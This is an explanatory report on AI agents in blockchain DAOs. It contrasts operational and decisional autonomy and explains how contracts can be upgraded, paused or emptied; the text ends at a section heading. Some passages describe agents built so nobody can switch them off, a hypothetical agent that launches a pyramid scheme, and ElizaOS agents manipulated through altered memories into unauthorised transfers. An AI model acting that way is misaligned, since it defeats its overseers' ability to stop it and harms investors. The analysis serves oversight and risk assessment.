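# AI agents in decentralised autonomous organisations: what a blockchain does and does not put beyond human control

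## What DAOs and on-chain AI agents are

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that keeps its money and rules in programs on a blockchain and usually changes them by a vote of its members. DAOs run exchanges and lending markets, pay for software and invest pooled money. In recent years developers have also connected AI agents to blockchains. An AI agent, in this setting, is a language model with software that lets it hold cryptocurrency, trade, post on social media and, if it has voting tokens, vote in a DAO. Some developers of these agents claim that no person, company or government can seize one or shut it down once it is running. The technology behind that claim works the same way with or without an AI, and a payment between two people illustrates most of it.

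### One payment

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, keep identical copies of. Suppose Ana has 20 coins and wants to send Ben 5. Her account is an entry in the ledger under a public address, and she controls it with a private key, a very large secret number that her wallet software stores. The wallet writes a short message with Ben's address, the amount, a fee of 0.01 coins and a running count of the account's transactions. It then computes a signature from the message and the key. Anyone can check the signature against Ana's address, but forging one without the key is meant to be infeasible. The running count prevents Ben from collecting twice by resubmitting the message.

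The wallet sends the message to a few nodes, which pass it on. The message then waits for a validator, an operator who helps decide which transactions enter the blockchain. Validators on Ethereum, the blockchain where much of the DAO idea developed, lock up a deposit in the chain's own currency, and the protocol picks one of them at a time to propose the next block, an ordered batch of transactions. The others check that each signature is valid and that each account has the money it is spending. If enough of them vote for the block, it joins the chain and every node updates its copy, lowering Ana's entry to 14.99 and raising Ben's by 5. According to DAO Wiki, a reference site for the field, every node "executes and records the same transactions".

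The nodes check only whether the signature is valid, not who signed, so a thief or a computer program with a copy of Ana's key can spend her coins.

### One proposal

A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain at its own address. It can hold coins and releases them only as its code provides. In *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (2014), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave the example of a client who wants to pay $500 for a website. The client puts the money into the contract, which pays out when the builder reports that the site is finished and the client agrees. If the client disagrees, a judge named in the contract decides after seven days. The contract needs a judge because its code cannot verify that the website exists. Buterin reserved the term "smart contract" for arrangements with a fixed number of parties, but developers now use it for any program on a blockchain, including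 those that make up a DAO.

Suppose a DAO has a million voting tokens and a contract that holds its treasury. A member wants the DAO to pay an auditor 50,000 coins, so she sends the voting contract a transaction containing the exact payment instruction, with the amount and the recipient's address. The contract records how many tokens each account holds at a set moment, so that nobody can vote and then sell the tokens to someone who votes with them again. Then the voting period opens. Under token-weighted voting, each token carries one vote, so the number of voters doesn't matter. If 2,000 members with 100 tokens each vote against the payment, a single investment fund with 300,000 tokens outvotes their combined 200,000.

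If the proposal passes and turnout meets the required minimum, someone must still send a transaction to make the contract carry out the decision, because a contract runs only when a transaction calls it. In many designs anyone can send this transaction, sometimes only after a compulsory delay. The contract then checks the tally and pays the auditor. The payment is "automatic" only in the sense that it doesn't need a treasurer's signature and no treasurer can refuse it.

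Many DAO decisions do not end this way. A legal guide from SCL, a British society for technology law, describes members voting on a third party's website, and passed proposals that the DAO can carry out only by instructing other people. Practitioners call whatever the nodes execute and record "on-chain" and everything else "off-chain". If members vote off-chain to pay the auditor, no money moves until someone with a key acts on the vote.

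### Why the model runs somewhere else

In practice, a language model cannot run as a smart contract on the blockchain itself. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) explain in *Trustless Autonomy* that a smart contract's security comes from every node independently verifying each instruction. This takes little computation when the instruction is to subtract 5 from 20, but too much when every node would have to repeat the work of a language model.

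Running a large language model on a blockchain would require every node to repeat the same computation. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Producing one word or fragment of a word takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 140 billion, so an answer of 500 such pieces takes 70 trillion. A single well-equipped server can do this in seconds. A blockchain with 10,000 nodes would need 10,000 copies of the model and 700 quadrillion operations, and whoever asked would have to pay fees for the answer. The nodes must also arrive at exactly the same result, but language models usually pick their words partly at random and rely on fractional arithmetic whose last digits can differ from chip to chip. Engineers can make a model's output repeatable, but it is harder to reduce the computation needed to repeat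 it on every node.

The models that have run on-chain are much smaller. Microsoft's *Leveraging blockchain to make machine learning models more accessible* describes a framework that keeps costs down by using perceptrons and nearest-centroid classifiers, which are among the simplest models in machine learning. Mafrur (2025) reviewed the leading platforms that sell AI-related tokens and found that many depend extensively on off-chain computation and have little intelligence on-chain.

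So an "on-chain agent" is usually a model running on an ordinary computer with access to a private key. The surrounding software collects messages, prices and account balances and puts them into the model's prompt. The model produces text, such as an instruction to buy a certain token. The software turns that text into a transaction, signs it with the key and sends it to the network, where it waits for a validator as Ana's payment did. The nodes can confirm that the signature is valid, but not that a model chose the purchase, which model it was, or that nobody edited the text before it was signed.

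Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people with experience of deploying on-chain AI agents and analysed ten public talks. One interviewee, a manager at a decentralised finance company, said that "the AI models themselves are not on-chain" and that the interactions take place on centralised platforms. Yet the term "on-chain" is used loosely, even in this study. It describes another interviewee's agent as fully on-chain, although the developer says the agent runs entirely in an enclave, a sealed part of a chip that is physically in somebody's building. When a project calls its agent on-chain, it is sensible to assume that the agent's money is on the chain but its model runs elsewhere.

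### From Buterin's definitions to the AI DAO

People hoped for an organisation that runs itself before language models existed. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, a scholarly glossary entry, traces the modern term to "decentralized autonomous corporation". Cryptocurrency enthusiasts used that phrase in forums a few years after Bitcoin appeared, and it spread more widely in 2013. In 2014, Buterin complained that no one knew what the words meant and tried to sort them out in a guide.

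He distinguished these systems by where they use people and where they use automation. In a plain decentralised organisation, people make the decisions and code on a blockchain enforces them. A DAO in some way makes decisions for itself but hires people for tasks it cannot do, an arrangement he described as "automation at the center, humans at the edges". A full AI needs no particular person anywhere. A DAO also differs from an application such as the file-sharing system BitTorrent because it has internal capital that it can use to reward people.

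Buterin admitted that the line between a decentralised organisation and a DAO is hard to draw, since whoever controls the information that reaches an automatic decision-maker controls the decision. He therefore distinguished them by how they treat a majority that colludes to steer the system, which is a fault in a DAO but the purpose of voting in a decentralised organisation. He applied this test to Bitcoin. In 2013 two versions of its software disagreed about whether one block was valid, and the chain split. The operators of the mining pools, which produce Bitcoin's blocks, conferred in an online chat and moved their machines to one branch, which overtook the other after six hours. The community approved, so by Buterin's test Bitcoin was not a DAO on that occasion, though he settled on calling it a DAO with an imperfection.

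By the same test, most organisations now called DAOs have people at the centre and belong in Buterin's other category. In the DAO that paid the auditor, for example, holders of a majority of tokens directed the treasury, as the designers intended.

His guide also contains an early sketch of the kind of agent this report is about, a program that runs a business on a rented server, uses its profits to rent more servers and copies itself onto them, without anyone needing to know that it exists. He thought such agents were among the hardest things to create because they would run in a hostile environment, where an unscrupulous hosting company could find the copies and replace them with ones that cheat.

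Trent McConaghy, the founder of Ocean Protocol, a project for trading data on blockchains, combined AI and DAOs in his 2016 writing on "AI DAOs". He reasoned that an AI lacked resources of its own and a DAO lacked the ability to decide. Together they would form a control loop on decentralised computers that takes in information, acts, and earns what it needs to keep running. It could accumulate wealth, and nobody could turn it off. The abstract of his 2017 talk *Blockchains for Artificial Intelligence*, listed on PyVideo, describes this as "AI that can own itself" and anticipates the first AI millionaires.

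McConaghy also suggested the more modest use of having software vote for token holders. They are busy, and votes fail because turnout is too low. *The Future of DAOs is Powered by AI*, published by Aragon, a company that makes tools for DAOs, takes up this suggestion and imagines an agent that always votes against creating new voting tokens. A few lines of ordinary code could follow that rule, but a member who uses a language model also hands over the judgement about how to vote. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), an overview of democracy in DAOs, warns that people would keep little control if agents took over most of the activity.

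### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, a chatbot, became by some accounts the first AI millionaire in 2024. The researcher Andy Ayrey built it on Llama, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on conversations with a modified version of the model Claude Opus. It posted on the social network X, often about how ideas spread, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen came across it there and decided to give it $50,000 in bitcoin. An anonymous developer then created a token called GOAT in response to its posts. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, put the token's total value at $300 million that October. Admirers had by then sent the bot's wallet enough GOAT to make it a millionaire on paper.

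Hu and colleagues write that the bot independently managed both its X account and its wallet. Ayrey contradicts them about the wallet in a statement relayed by ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*: "The wallet of truth_terminal is managed by me". He is the better source on this point because he had every reason to know who held the key. He added that the bot wrote all its posts itself, but in an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he explained that he selected among branches of the model's output and steered towards the novel ones. The interview calls him the "human operator" and describes the bot's freedom to post as limited. The account was also on a platform owned by a company, and the bot did not issue the token that made it rich.

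Ayrey did not want to keep control of the money. He promised to leave the bot's holdings alone until there was a transparent way to govern them, and planned to transfer the wallet to a trust or similar legal body. Hu and colleagues describe the plan as a charitable trust that would hold the assets, with a board of trustees to guide the AI's development and teach it that "it lives in a society". They point out that the plan depended on Ayrey's goodwill, and that someone else could launch an agent with no oversight.

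According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, a foundation was later set up to manage the bot's wallet and intellectual property and protect the bot from outside interference, as a short-term step towards making it an autonomous entity. Jakobson reported in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that Ayrey, rather than the bot, sold its holdings of another token, Fartcoin, privately and on condition that they be "held responsibly". Truth Terminal showed that a chatbot can attract a fortune, but it didn't test whether a chatbot can keep one against the wishes of the person who holds the key.

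### The claim

Later projects have tried to run agents without a person in Ayrey's role. The developer whose agent runs in an enclave told Hu and colleagues that he cannot get into its email or X account, and that it registers, posts and acts with no human intervention. Another interviewee gave a commercial reason for this setup, saying that investors trust an agent that holds its own keys because no person can dump the tokens on them. A third liked that an agent can keep executing the policy as people come and go.

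The boldest version of this idea appears in an essay published by the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. The essay predicts that AIs will organise themselves as DAOs, which rely on public blockchains and "not the state" to operate. It argues that governments cannot control these AIs because a state "cannot kill or meaningfully punish an AI". But a government that can switch off the servers or freeze the money does not need to punish an AI to control it.

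Builders of what they call self-sovereign agents aim to close that gap. Once launched, these agents are meant to hold their own private keys and make their own decisions, on computers where, as Hu and colleagues put it, "no central platform can easily shut them down". They define sovereignty as an agent's control over its own resources and behaviour in an environment "where no higher power can override its decisions".

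## Separate operational autonomy from decisional autonomy

The builders of self-sovereign agents claim both that the agent makes its own decisions and that nobody can stop it. People conflate these claims because the word "autonomous" covers both, but they need different evidence. A record of clever trades doesn't show that the server will stay on, and a program that nobody can switch off may do nothing but pay out a fixed sum every month.

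### The two definitions

A talk at EthCC, an Ethereum conference, gave each property its own name. De Filippi and Fannizadeh (2025), in *When operational autonomy of blockchains meets decisional autonomy of AI*, proposed that smart contracts supply operational autonomy and AI supplies decisional autonomy. They were interested in the legal problems that arise when the two meet, and the published summary of the talk does not define either term. The pairing with blockchains and AI suggests these definitions:

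- Operational autonomy is the degree to which a system keeps running as written although someone wants to stop or alter it.
- Decisional autonomy is the degree to which a system itself selects what to do, where no person or fixed rule has settled the choice.

Suppose Ana puts 12 coins into a smart contract that lets Ben withdraw one a month and that nobody, including Ana, can change. If she later regrets this, she cannot get the remaining coins back. The contract has a great deal of operational autonomy, but it has no decisional autonomy because Ana's code fixes the amount, the recipient and the timing.

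Suppose Ana instead rents a server to run a language model that reads Ben's messages each month and sends him an amount based on his apparent needs. The model has some decisional autonomy because nobody chose the amounts beforehand. But Ana can end the arrangement by cancelling the server.

### Other names for the division

A year after the talk, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) made almost the same distinction in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), an academic research group. They noted that AI researchers and blockchain developers mean different things by "autonomous". In AI research, an autonomous system acts on its own perception, learning and experience instead of strictly following pre-programmed rules, which the survey calls "intelligence autonomy". Blockchain developers call a program autonomous if it withstands tampering,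 censorship and shutdown, which the survey calls "execution autonomy".

Execution autonomy and operational autonomy mean nearly the same thing. Intelligence autonomy and decisional autonomy differ more, because intelligence autonomy depends on how a system works and decisional autonomy depends on which choices people leave to it. A very capable model that drafts payments for a treasurer to approve has a lot of intelligence autonomy but little decisional autonomy, since the treasurer makes each choice. Decisional autonomy also does not require much learning. Hu and colleagues point out that current agents can store a bad experience in a memory file, but the fixed, pre-trained models they run on do not change because of it. Such an agent learns very little, but it can still choose which token to buy.

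Hu and colleagues distinguish autonomy from sovereignty, which rules out any higher power. In their sense, an autonomous agent perceives, decides and acts towards its goals without continuous human oversight, though a higher power may still be able to take control of it. So their "autonomy" is roughly decisional autonomy, and "sovereignty" adds operational autonomy. One developer they interviewed called self-sovereignty "the next level after autonomous".

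Treating these as levels leaves no place for Ana's payment contract, which decides nothing but which nobody can override. Sovereignty in this sense is also all or nothing. Two of the same researchers later relaxed that in *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026), which describes a spectrum set by "infrastructural hardness", the degree to which the underlying technology resists intervention or collapse. This version of sovereignty is much closer to operational autonomy.

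In *Decentralized Organizations*, Gandorfer and Micheler (2025) trace the word "autonomous" in "decentralised autonomous organisation" to two ideas: the members' hope of independence from the law and from established economic structures, and the automatic enforcement of rules by smart contracts. They judge that DAOs have only partly achieved either. Neither idea requires a machine to choose anything, so Buterin's 2014 definition, under which a DAO in some way makes decisions for itself, required more than most later uses of the word.

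Siddarth and Nabben, in an essay for the magazine *Noema*, compare AI and blockchain by the freedom each promises people. AI's "autonomy of outcome" would free people from labour and need, while the "autonomy of process" that blockchain enthusiasts want would free them from control. Because both terms describe human freedom, they don't help to classify machines. An agent that nobody can stop might reduce both kinds of freedom.

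Robotics engineers used the terms "operational autonomy" and "decisional autonomy" some twenty years before the EthCC talk. Gancet and Lacroix (2004) applied them in *Embedding heterogeneous levels of decisional autonomy in multi-robot systems* to COMETS, a European project to monitor forest fires with a mixed fleet of drones. An operator controlled some of the drones directly. Drones with operational autonomy carried out simple tasks, such as taking off, flying to a point and landing, in a sequence that a central station planned and monitored. Drones with decisional autonomy received a mission and planned the tasks themselves.

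In robotics, "decisional autonomy" meant much the same as it does for AI agents, but "operational autonomy" did not. Gancet and Lacroix wanted the central station to be able to take control even of drones that planned for themselves. In *Decision making in multi-UAVs systems*, Lacroix, Alami and colleagues (2007) required that a human operator be able to take over any drone at any level of control. The two terms described lower and higher levels of delegation on one scale, and the engineers meant every drone on that scale to be easy to stop. In the blockchain sense, a system with high operational autonomy is one that its own operator may be unable to stop.

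### Who could stop it, how, and how fast

Assessing operational autonomy means identifying who could stop or alter the system, how, and how fast. For the model that sends money to Ben, Ana could cancel the server within minutes, and the hosting company could do so without her. If the model runs on an AI company's computers and her software only sends it requests, that company could also halt the agent at once by closing her account. Far fewer parties could stop or alter the contract that pays Ben. As Hu and Rong note, no single party, including the person who deployed it, can modify or end a smart contract unless its design allows this.

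The list should include everyone who is able to intervene, whether or not they have the right to. Hu and Rong borrow a distinction from the political scientist Stephen Krasner between authority, a recognised right to act, and control, which someone can exercise by force or technical means without that right. A judge may have authority over a program that no one can reach, while a technician in a data centre can unplug a customer's agent without having any authority over it. For the same reason, giving an agent legal personhood would not by itself make it harder to switch off.

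It should also include groups. Much of the writing on sovereign agents is about whether anyone can end them "unilaterally", but people who each hold part of a key, or a majority of a DAO's voters, may be able to end an agent by acting together.

Whether a power to stop the system is useful depends on how quickly people can use it. If an agent can lose a DAO's whole treasury in ten minutes and the members need three days to pass a vote that pauses it, they cannot use that power to prevent the loss, though they may still be able to prevent the next one.

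Someone can also have the power to stop an agent but not to alter it. The owner of a computer with an enclave can turn the computer off, although the enclave should prevent the owner from changing what the agent does while it is on. The claim that nobody can stop an agent therefore covers everything the system depends on, including the contract, the chain, the money, the computers and the people who run them, and it is false if anyone can stop the agent through even one of these.

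### Which choices nobody had settled

Assessing decisional autonomy requires a different list, one of the choices involved in operating the system. Its decisional autonomy consists of those that no rule fixed in advance and that no person makes or approves.

A DAO might let a model trade with part of its treasury. The members voted for a list of five tokens that it may buy, and a contract rejects any trade above 1,000 coins. The model chooses when to trade, which of the five tokens to buy and how much to spend up to the limit. Requiring a member to approve each trade takes these choices away from the model only if the member really considers them, rather than approving everything unread. People can also mistake a human's choices for a model's. The public credited Truth Terminal with some choices that Andy Ayrey made by selecting among branches of its output.

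The drone engineers Gancet and Lacroix used much the same method. They defined a robot's level of autonomy as the amount of decision-making machinery on board, and checked which of execution, coordination, planning and task allocation the central station kept. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that there is no agreed measure of autonomy for AI agents, and suggests a scale from a system that does a single automated task to one that does all tasks "without oversight or control". The top of that scale again mixes the two properties, because an agent could perform every task without supervision on a server that its owner can switch off at any moment.

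*The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy* (2022) quotes a definition of autonomy that the US Defense Science Board considered: the capability to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" in pursuit of goals, based on the system's knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. This definition helps with borderline cases. An agent that only votes yes or no on members' proposals selects among courses of action. If it also writes proposals, it composes them too and has more decisional autonomy. A lottery contract has no decisional autonomy, even though nobody knows the winner beforehand, because it follows a fixed rule and doesn't weigh any information about the players.

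### Whether a model that follows a prompt decides anything

A sceptic could object that no choice is ever left unsettled. A person wrote the prompt, engineers trained and then froze the model, and the output follows from the two by arithmetic. If the software always picks the most likely next word, and the engineers have removed the small differences between chips, the same prompt will produce the same trade every time, much as the same transaction produces the same result in a contract. On this view, people made the decision when they wrote the instruction, and the model merely carries it out.

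The objection is nearly right when the instruction is narrow. An agent ordered always to vote against new voting tokens decides little except whether a proposal creates them. A broad goal leaves the agent much more to decide. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent that has access to cryptocurrency, is told to increase its holdings, and does so by launching a pyramid scheme in a smart contract. Whoever wrote the prompt chose the goal, and perhaps deserves blame for such a careless choice, but did not choose a pyramid scheme and may never have thought of one. The most autonomous drones in Lacroix and colleagues' scheme work the same way, since the ground station "only expresses high level goals" and the drones decide how to achieve them.

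The point about arithmetic doesn't change this. If a model's output is repeatable, someone could run it in advance on the same inputs to see what it will do. But until someone does so and accepts the result, no person has settled the choice. The engineers didn't settle it by training the model, because they wrote no rule for this case, whereas Ana wrote one for Ben's monthly coin. A fund manager whose clients ask for growth is also following instructions, but people still say the manager picks the shares.

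The objection does show that an agent's decisional autonomy depends heavily on how its prompt is worded. Two agents with the same model and wallet but different prompts can differ greatly in what they get to decide.

### Four systems compared

Since either property can be high while the other is low, there are four combinations.

| | Someone can readily stop or alter it | Very hard for anyone to stop or alter |
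|---|---|---|
| **People or fixed rules settle the choices** | A DAO whose members vote on everything | A fixed smart contract |
| **The system selects for itself** | A trading agent on a cloud server | An agent sealed in an enclave, if nobody can update it or switch it off |

The fixed contract and the cloud agent are the clear cases. Ana's payment contract is fixed, though many contracts are less fixed than they look because developers build in ways to modify them. The cloud agent may trade all night without asking anyone, but Hu and colleagues note that its owner can shut it down at any moment and that the model provider also has a kill switch.

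The DAO is harder to place, because operational autonomy always depends on who is trying to stop the system. The DAO's software selects nothing, since the members make every choice. A majority can also change course, so the DAO has little operational autonomy in relation to the majority. It may have a lot in relation to everyone else. A member with 100 tokens cannot stop the payment to the auditor, and neither can an outsider who thinks the money is theirs.

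The builders of a sealed agent have to prove that it is as autonomous as they claim. Allen and colleagues list three things that a trusted computer may offer: confidentiality, integrity (nobody has tampered with the computation) and availability (the computer keeps working when users need it). Enclaves offer the first two, while availability is the strength of blockchains. The operator of the enclave's machine can interrupt the agent or even return it to an earlier saved state. The developer may also have kept a key that allows updates. Without other machines ready to take over, a sealed agent can be as easy to stop as the one in the cloud, though harder to alter.

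De Filippi and Fannizadeh named two ways to combine the two kinds of autonomy: blockchain systems that rely on AI models to make decisions, and DAOs governed by AI. Both add machine decisions to a system that is hard to stop, but some parts of the result may be easier to stop than others. If a contract releases money only on the orders of a model that runs on a company's server, the company can shut down the model, and the contract will remain on the chain with money in it that nobody can move. The pyramid scheme has the opposite problem, because its victims could persuade a hosting company to switch off the agent and still face the contract it left behind. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* warns that if the agent were decentralised too, there might be no way to take down either.

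### Wallets and proofs

Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet gives an AI agent only automation, although companies that build such wallets often claim it makes the agent autonomous because the agent can then earn, spend and "survive" on its own. With a wallet, the agent can trade and pay by program without waiting for a person to approve each transaction, but its model is no more intelligent than before, and an administrator can still shut down the server. The automation doesn't require a blockchain, since AI agents already use conventional financial services by program. Allen and colleagues think a blockchain can add neutrality, so that the payment system treats an agent's transaction the same as a person's.

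They are right about intelligence and shutdown, but a wallet can change how much the agent decides. If a treasurer used to approve every payment and the new wallet removes that step, the agent now makes decisions that the treasurer used to make. Removing the approval has increased its decisional autonomy, although the model is the same. The DAO could have kept the approval by using a wallet that needs a second signature. A wallet may also help an agent last longer by paying its server bills, but a hosting company can refuse the money.

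An agent that nobody can tamper with may still decide badly, and assuming otherwise is the other common error. Allen and colleagues point out that a blockchain record of a model's answer does not even prove that the model ran. An enclave can supply better evidence through an attestation, a signed statement that particular code is running inside it, and some computationally intensive cryptographic methods can prove that the computation was done correctly. Neither shows that the answer was sensible. A published fingerprint of the model's parameters lets users check which model they are getting, but even someone with the parameters has no generally effective way to detect a backdoor planted during training.

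The same limit applies to the information an agent acts on. An oracle, a service that brings outside data to a smart contract, can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website but not that the report is accurate. Allen and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers induced agents built with ElizaOS, a widely used framework for cryptocurrency agents, to make unauthorised transactions by slightly altering their stored memories. An enclave can keep a dishonest host from altering those memories, but it cannot stop a stranger from writing a misleading post on a social network that the agent reads. If the agent then sends its money to that stranger, the code has still run as written and the attestation is still valid. Hu and colleagues add that sealing an agent in this way may increase the harm from a flawed decision, especially if its builders left no kill switch.

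## Check whether the contract can be changed, paused or emptied

Some of the most heavily used smart contracts on Ethereum can be changed or deleted. The claim that nobody can stop an on-chain agent usually relies on the belief that its contracts cannot be. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025), the source of the pyramid scheme example, says that smart contracts "cannot be deleted or changed", but later softens this to "in most cases".

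### What stays fixed

Once a developer deploys code at an Ethereum address, nobody can edit that code. ConsenSys Diligence's *Upgradeability Is a Bug* (2019) argues that this makes trust unnecessary, because an investor can read the code and know what it will do, whatever its author wants.

Ana's payment contract gives her no special role. A contract has an owner or administrator only if its developer writes that role into the code, as *Decentralization Paradox* (2022) points out. Even then, the owner may have no power to do harm, so *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) separates contracts that merely have an owner from those whose owner can affect other users.

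Until 2024, an Ethereum contract could contain an instruction that erased the contract's code. According to *On-Chain Analysis of Smart Contract Dependency Risks on Ethereum* (Jin, Liu and Monperrus, 2025), since a network upgrade that year the instruction removes a contract only if it runs in the transaction that creates the contract. It still sends the contract's coins to another address, so a contract may keep its code but lose its coins.

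### How a fixed address runs new code

Developers get round immutability by splitting a program into two contracts. A proxy holds the money and the records at a permanent address, and a logic contract holds the instructions.

Suppose Ana had built her payment contract this way. When Ben calls the proxy to withdraw his coin, it reads the logic contract's address from its own storage and runs that contract's code using an instruction named DELEGATECALL. The code runs as if it belonged to the proxy, so it checks the proxy's record of Ben's last withdrawal and pays him from the proxy's coins. To upgrade, Ana deploys another logic contract and replaces the stored address. Ben sees the same proxy with the same balance, but his next call runs the new code, which might pay him half a coin or let Ana withdraw everything.

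Ethereum's developer guide *Upgrading smart contracts* distinguishes upgradeability from mutability. The distinction is correct, since neither piece of Ana's code ever changes, but it doesn't help Ben.

Many proxies can't be upgraded because they are clones with the target address written permanently into their code. Some contracts can be upgraded without a proxy, for example when a fixed main contract calls a separate module that the owner can replace. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) reconstructed 4,692 series of upgrades made through proxies and 4,337 made through replaceable modules or separate data contracts, so a search for proxies alone would have missed about half of these series.

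### Powers that leave the code alone

Trail of Bits' *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk* (2025) lists functions that a lending protocol often reserves for privileged accounts, including upgrading the contract, choosing which assets to accept, setting interest rates, choosing the price oracle, collecting fees and pausing. Some of these can cost users their money without any change to the contract's code. For example, whoever chooses the oracle could pick one that overstates the price of a worthless token, then borrow against that token.

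A pause function usually sets a switch in the contract's storage, and other functions refuse to run while the switch is on. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) classifies such powers by how much they stop and who can trigger them. At the lending protocol Aave, a designated group can pause a single market. MakerDAO, which issues a stablecoin, used a governance process in March 2023 to pause one module that exchanged USDC. In the paper's review of 705 exploits, interventions aimed at one account or feature contained the damage at least as often as those that stopped a whole protocol or chain. An inspector should check whether a pause covers withdrawals, because if it does, whoever holds the pause key can trap everyone's money without being able to take it.

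A contract can also have a function that takes the money out. Zellic's *Centralization risks*, part of a security audit of two exchanges, describes contracts whose upgrades must go through a timelock, a compulsory delay. But a separate account that signs withdrawal requests could withdraw all the assets, a risk that an inspector who asked only about upgrades would have missed.

### The order of inspection

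The inspection starts with the code behind the address. Blockchain explorers, the websites that display the ledger, often identify this code, but not reliably. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) found that two leading explorers failed to recognise 64,273 of 83,085 contracts that had gone through upgrades, and showed false code for another 319. A developer can make an explorer show false code by putting a decoy address in the standard storage location, where explorers look, and storing the real code's address elsewhere. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that the documentation for 297 of 307 applications with proxies omitted some or all of their logic contracts' addresses. The inspector therefore has to trace which code runs when someone calls the contract.

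The inspector next lists the privileged functions, which check who is calling before they proceed. The list should include any function that grants privileges, since an account that can appoint a pauser can appoint itself. Many developers don't publish readable source code. *Proxion* (2024), a study of Ethereum's proxies, found no such code for about 90% of the proxies. Where it is missing, the inspector has to work from the compiled code, and should not pass a contract that nobody has managed to read.

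The inspector must then identify who can call each function. Many contracts have an owner() function, but the address it returns is often not the one with the power to upgrade the contract. The two differed in 390 of the 656 contracts in Tesseract Academy's *USDC Has a Different Upgrade Key on Every Chain* (2026), a census of well-known protocols and tokens. This happens because a proxy forwards the query to its logic contract, whose code may define an owner with different powers. The address in the proxy's own administrator slot is more relevant, but in 556 of the 656 cases it belonged to another contract with its own controller.

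So the inspector has to trace the power until it reaches a key, a committee or a vote. Tesseract Academy's paths ended at a group of keyholders in 335 cases, a single private key in 132, a timelock in 109, renounced control in 7 and an unclassified contract in 73. A timelock shouldn't count as an end, because it determines when someone can act, not who can. Even a complete path leads only to an address. The ledger doesn't record whether a single key is on somebody's laptop or in a vault that opens only with several executives' approval.

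### Committees, votes and abandoned keys

A multi-signature contract, or multisig, acts only after a set number of keyholders have signed, such as three out of five. *Trusting a Smart Contract Means Trusting Its Owners* (2023) concludes that this reduces the risk from stolen keys but doesn't remove it, because thieves have sometimes obtained several. The number of signatures required matters more than the name "multisig", because one signature was enough in eight of Tesseract Academy's 335 multisigs.

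The keys must also be independent of each other. *Lessons Not Learned* (2026), a study of thefts from bridges, which move assets between blockchains, gives the example of Shibarium, where one Amazon cloud account held ten of the twelve validator keys. At AFX Trade, attackers obtained five of seven keys through a single internal control system. Neither fact would have been visible on the ledger.

If the power rests with a vote, the inspector has to find out who can win it. In *Systematizing DAO Governance*, Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) studied DAOs in which token holders can lend their votes to delegates. Across 52 of them, the largest delegate held a median of about 42% of the delegated votes, and the ten largest held about 98%. In roughly two-thirds of the DAOs where they could check, the largest delegate alone could meet the minimum turnout. Other voters could still have defeated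 that delegate, so this doesn't prove control, but a vote of thousands of members may depend on very few people. Wang and colleagues also record a malicious upgrade that passed by vote at the lending protocol Atlantis Loans in 2023 and cost about $1 million.

An owner can also give up the role by setting the owner's address to zero, and then nobody can call the functions reserved for the owner. The inspector should confirm that this is permanent. *An Empirical Study of Protocols in Smart Contracts* (2021) describes contracts with a "lock" feature, which clears the owner's address but saves a copy so that the owner can take back control later. Other roles, such as a pauser, may also remain, and if the contract is a proxy, someone may still be able to upgrade it even when owner() returns zero.

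### How many contracts someone can change

The answer depends heavily on which contracts a study counts.

| Source | Contracts examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | All 50.8 million on Ethereum, to September 2022 | Past transactions, with a manual check of a sample | 14.2% were active proxies; about a third of the groups of similar proxies allowed upgrades |
| *Proxion* | 36 million active on Ethereum, to October 2023 | Simulated execution | 54.2% were proxies; 89% of these had a permanent target, and 99.7% had never had an upgrade |
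| Wang and colleagues | Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, to 2023 | Past transactions and code analysis | 830,387 upgradeable contracts, of which about 10% had had an upgrade |
| Tesseract Academy | 6,316 from lists of protocols and tokens on seven chains, August 2026 | Reading known storage locations | 28.9% were upgradeable |

*Proxion* found that proxies without a permanent target made up about 6% of Ethereum's active contracts. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) found that 3% of 44 million contracts were upgradeable proxies. These shares are low partly because clones dominate the total. Jin and colleagues found that eleven deployers had created half of the 41 million contracts in existence at the end of 2024. Detection errors can also distort the counts. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns* (2023), about 70% of the contracts that a first scan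 flagged as upgradeable proxies turned out not to be.

Tesseract Academy's figure of 28.9% is a better guide to the contracts a DAO is likely to use, but it may well be too low because the method would miss swappable modules. Tesseract Academy could trace control of only 656 of the 1,827 upgradeable contracts, so its figures on who can change them are less reliable.

Evidence on the largest protocols comes from small samples. For *Who Controls Your DeFi Deposits?*, Nick Hill used an AI coding agent in April 2026 to compare administrators' powers at six major lending protocols. The two on Ethereum announced changes one or two days before they took effect. The four on Solana, another blockchain, let administrators make changes immediately. Hill began the work after attackers spent six months befriending the people who held the keys to Drift, a Solana protocol, and then took $285 million in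 minutes. *87% of Top Solana DeFi Protocols Are Upgradeable*, by SolScan Research, reports that 13 of 15 leading Solana protocols had kept an upgrade key, though this is a brief, self-published scan.

### A contract that nobody can repair

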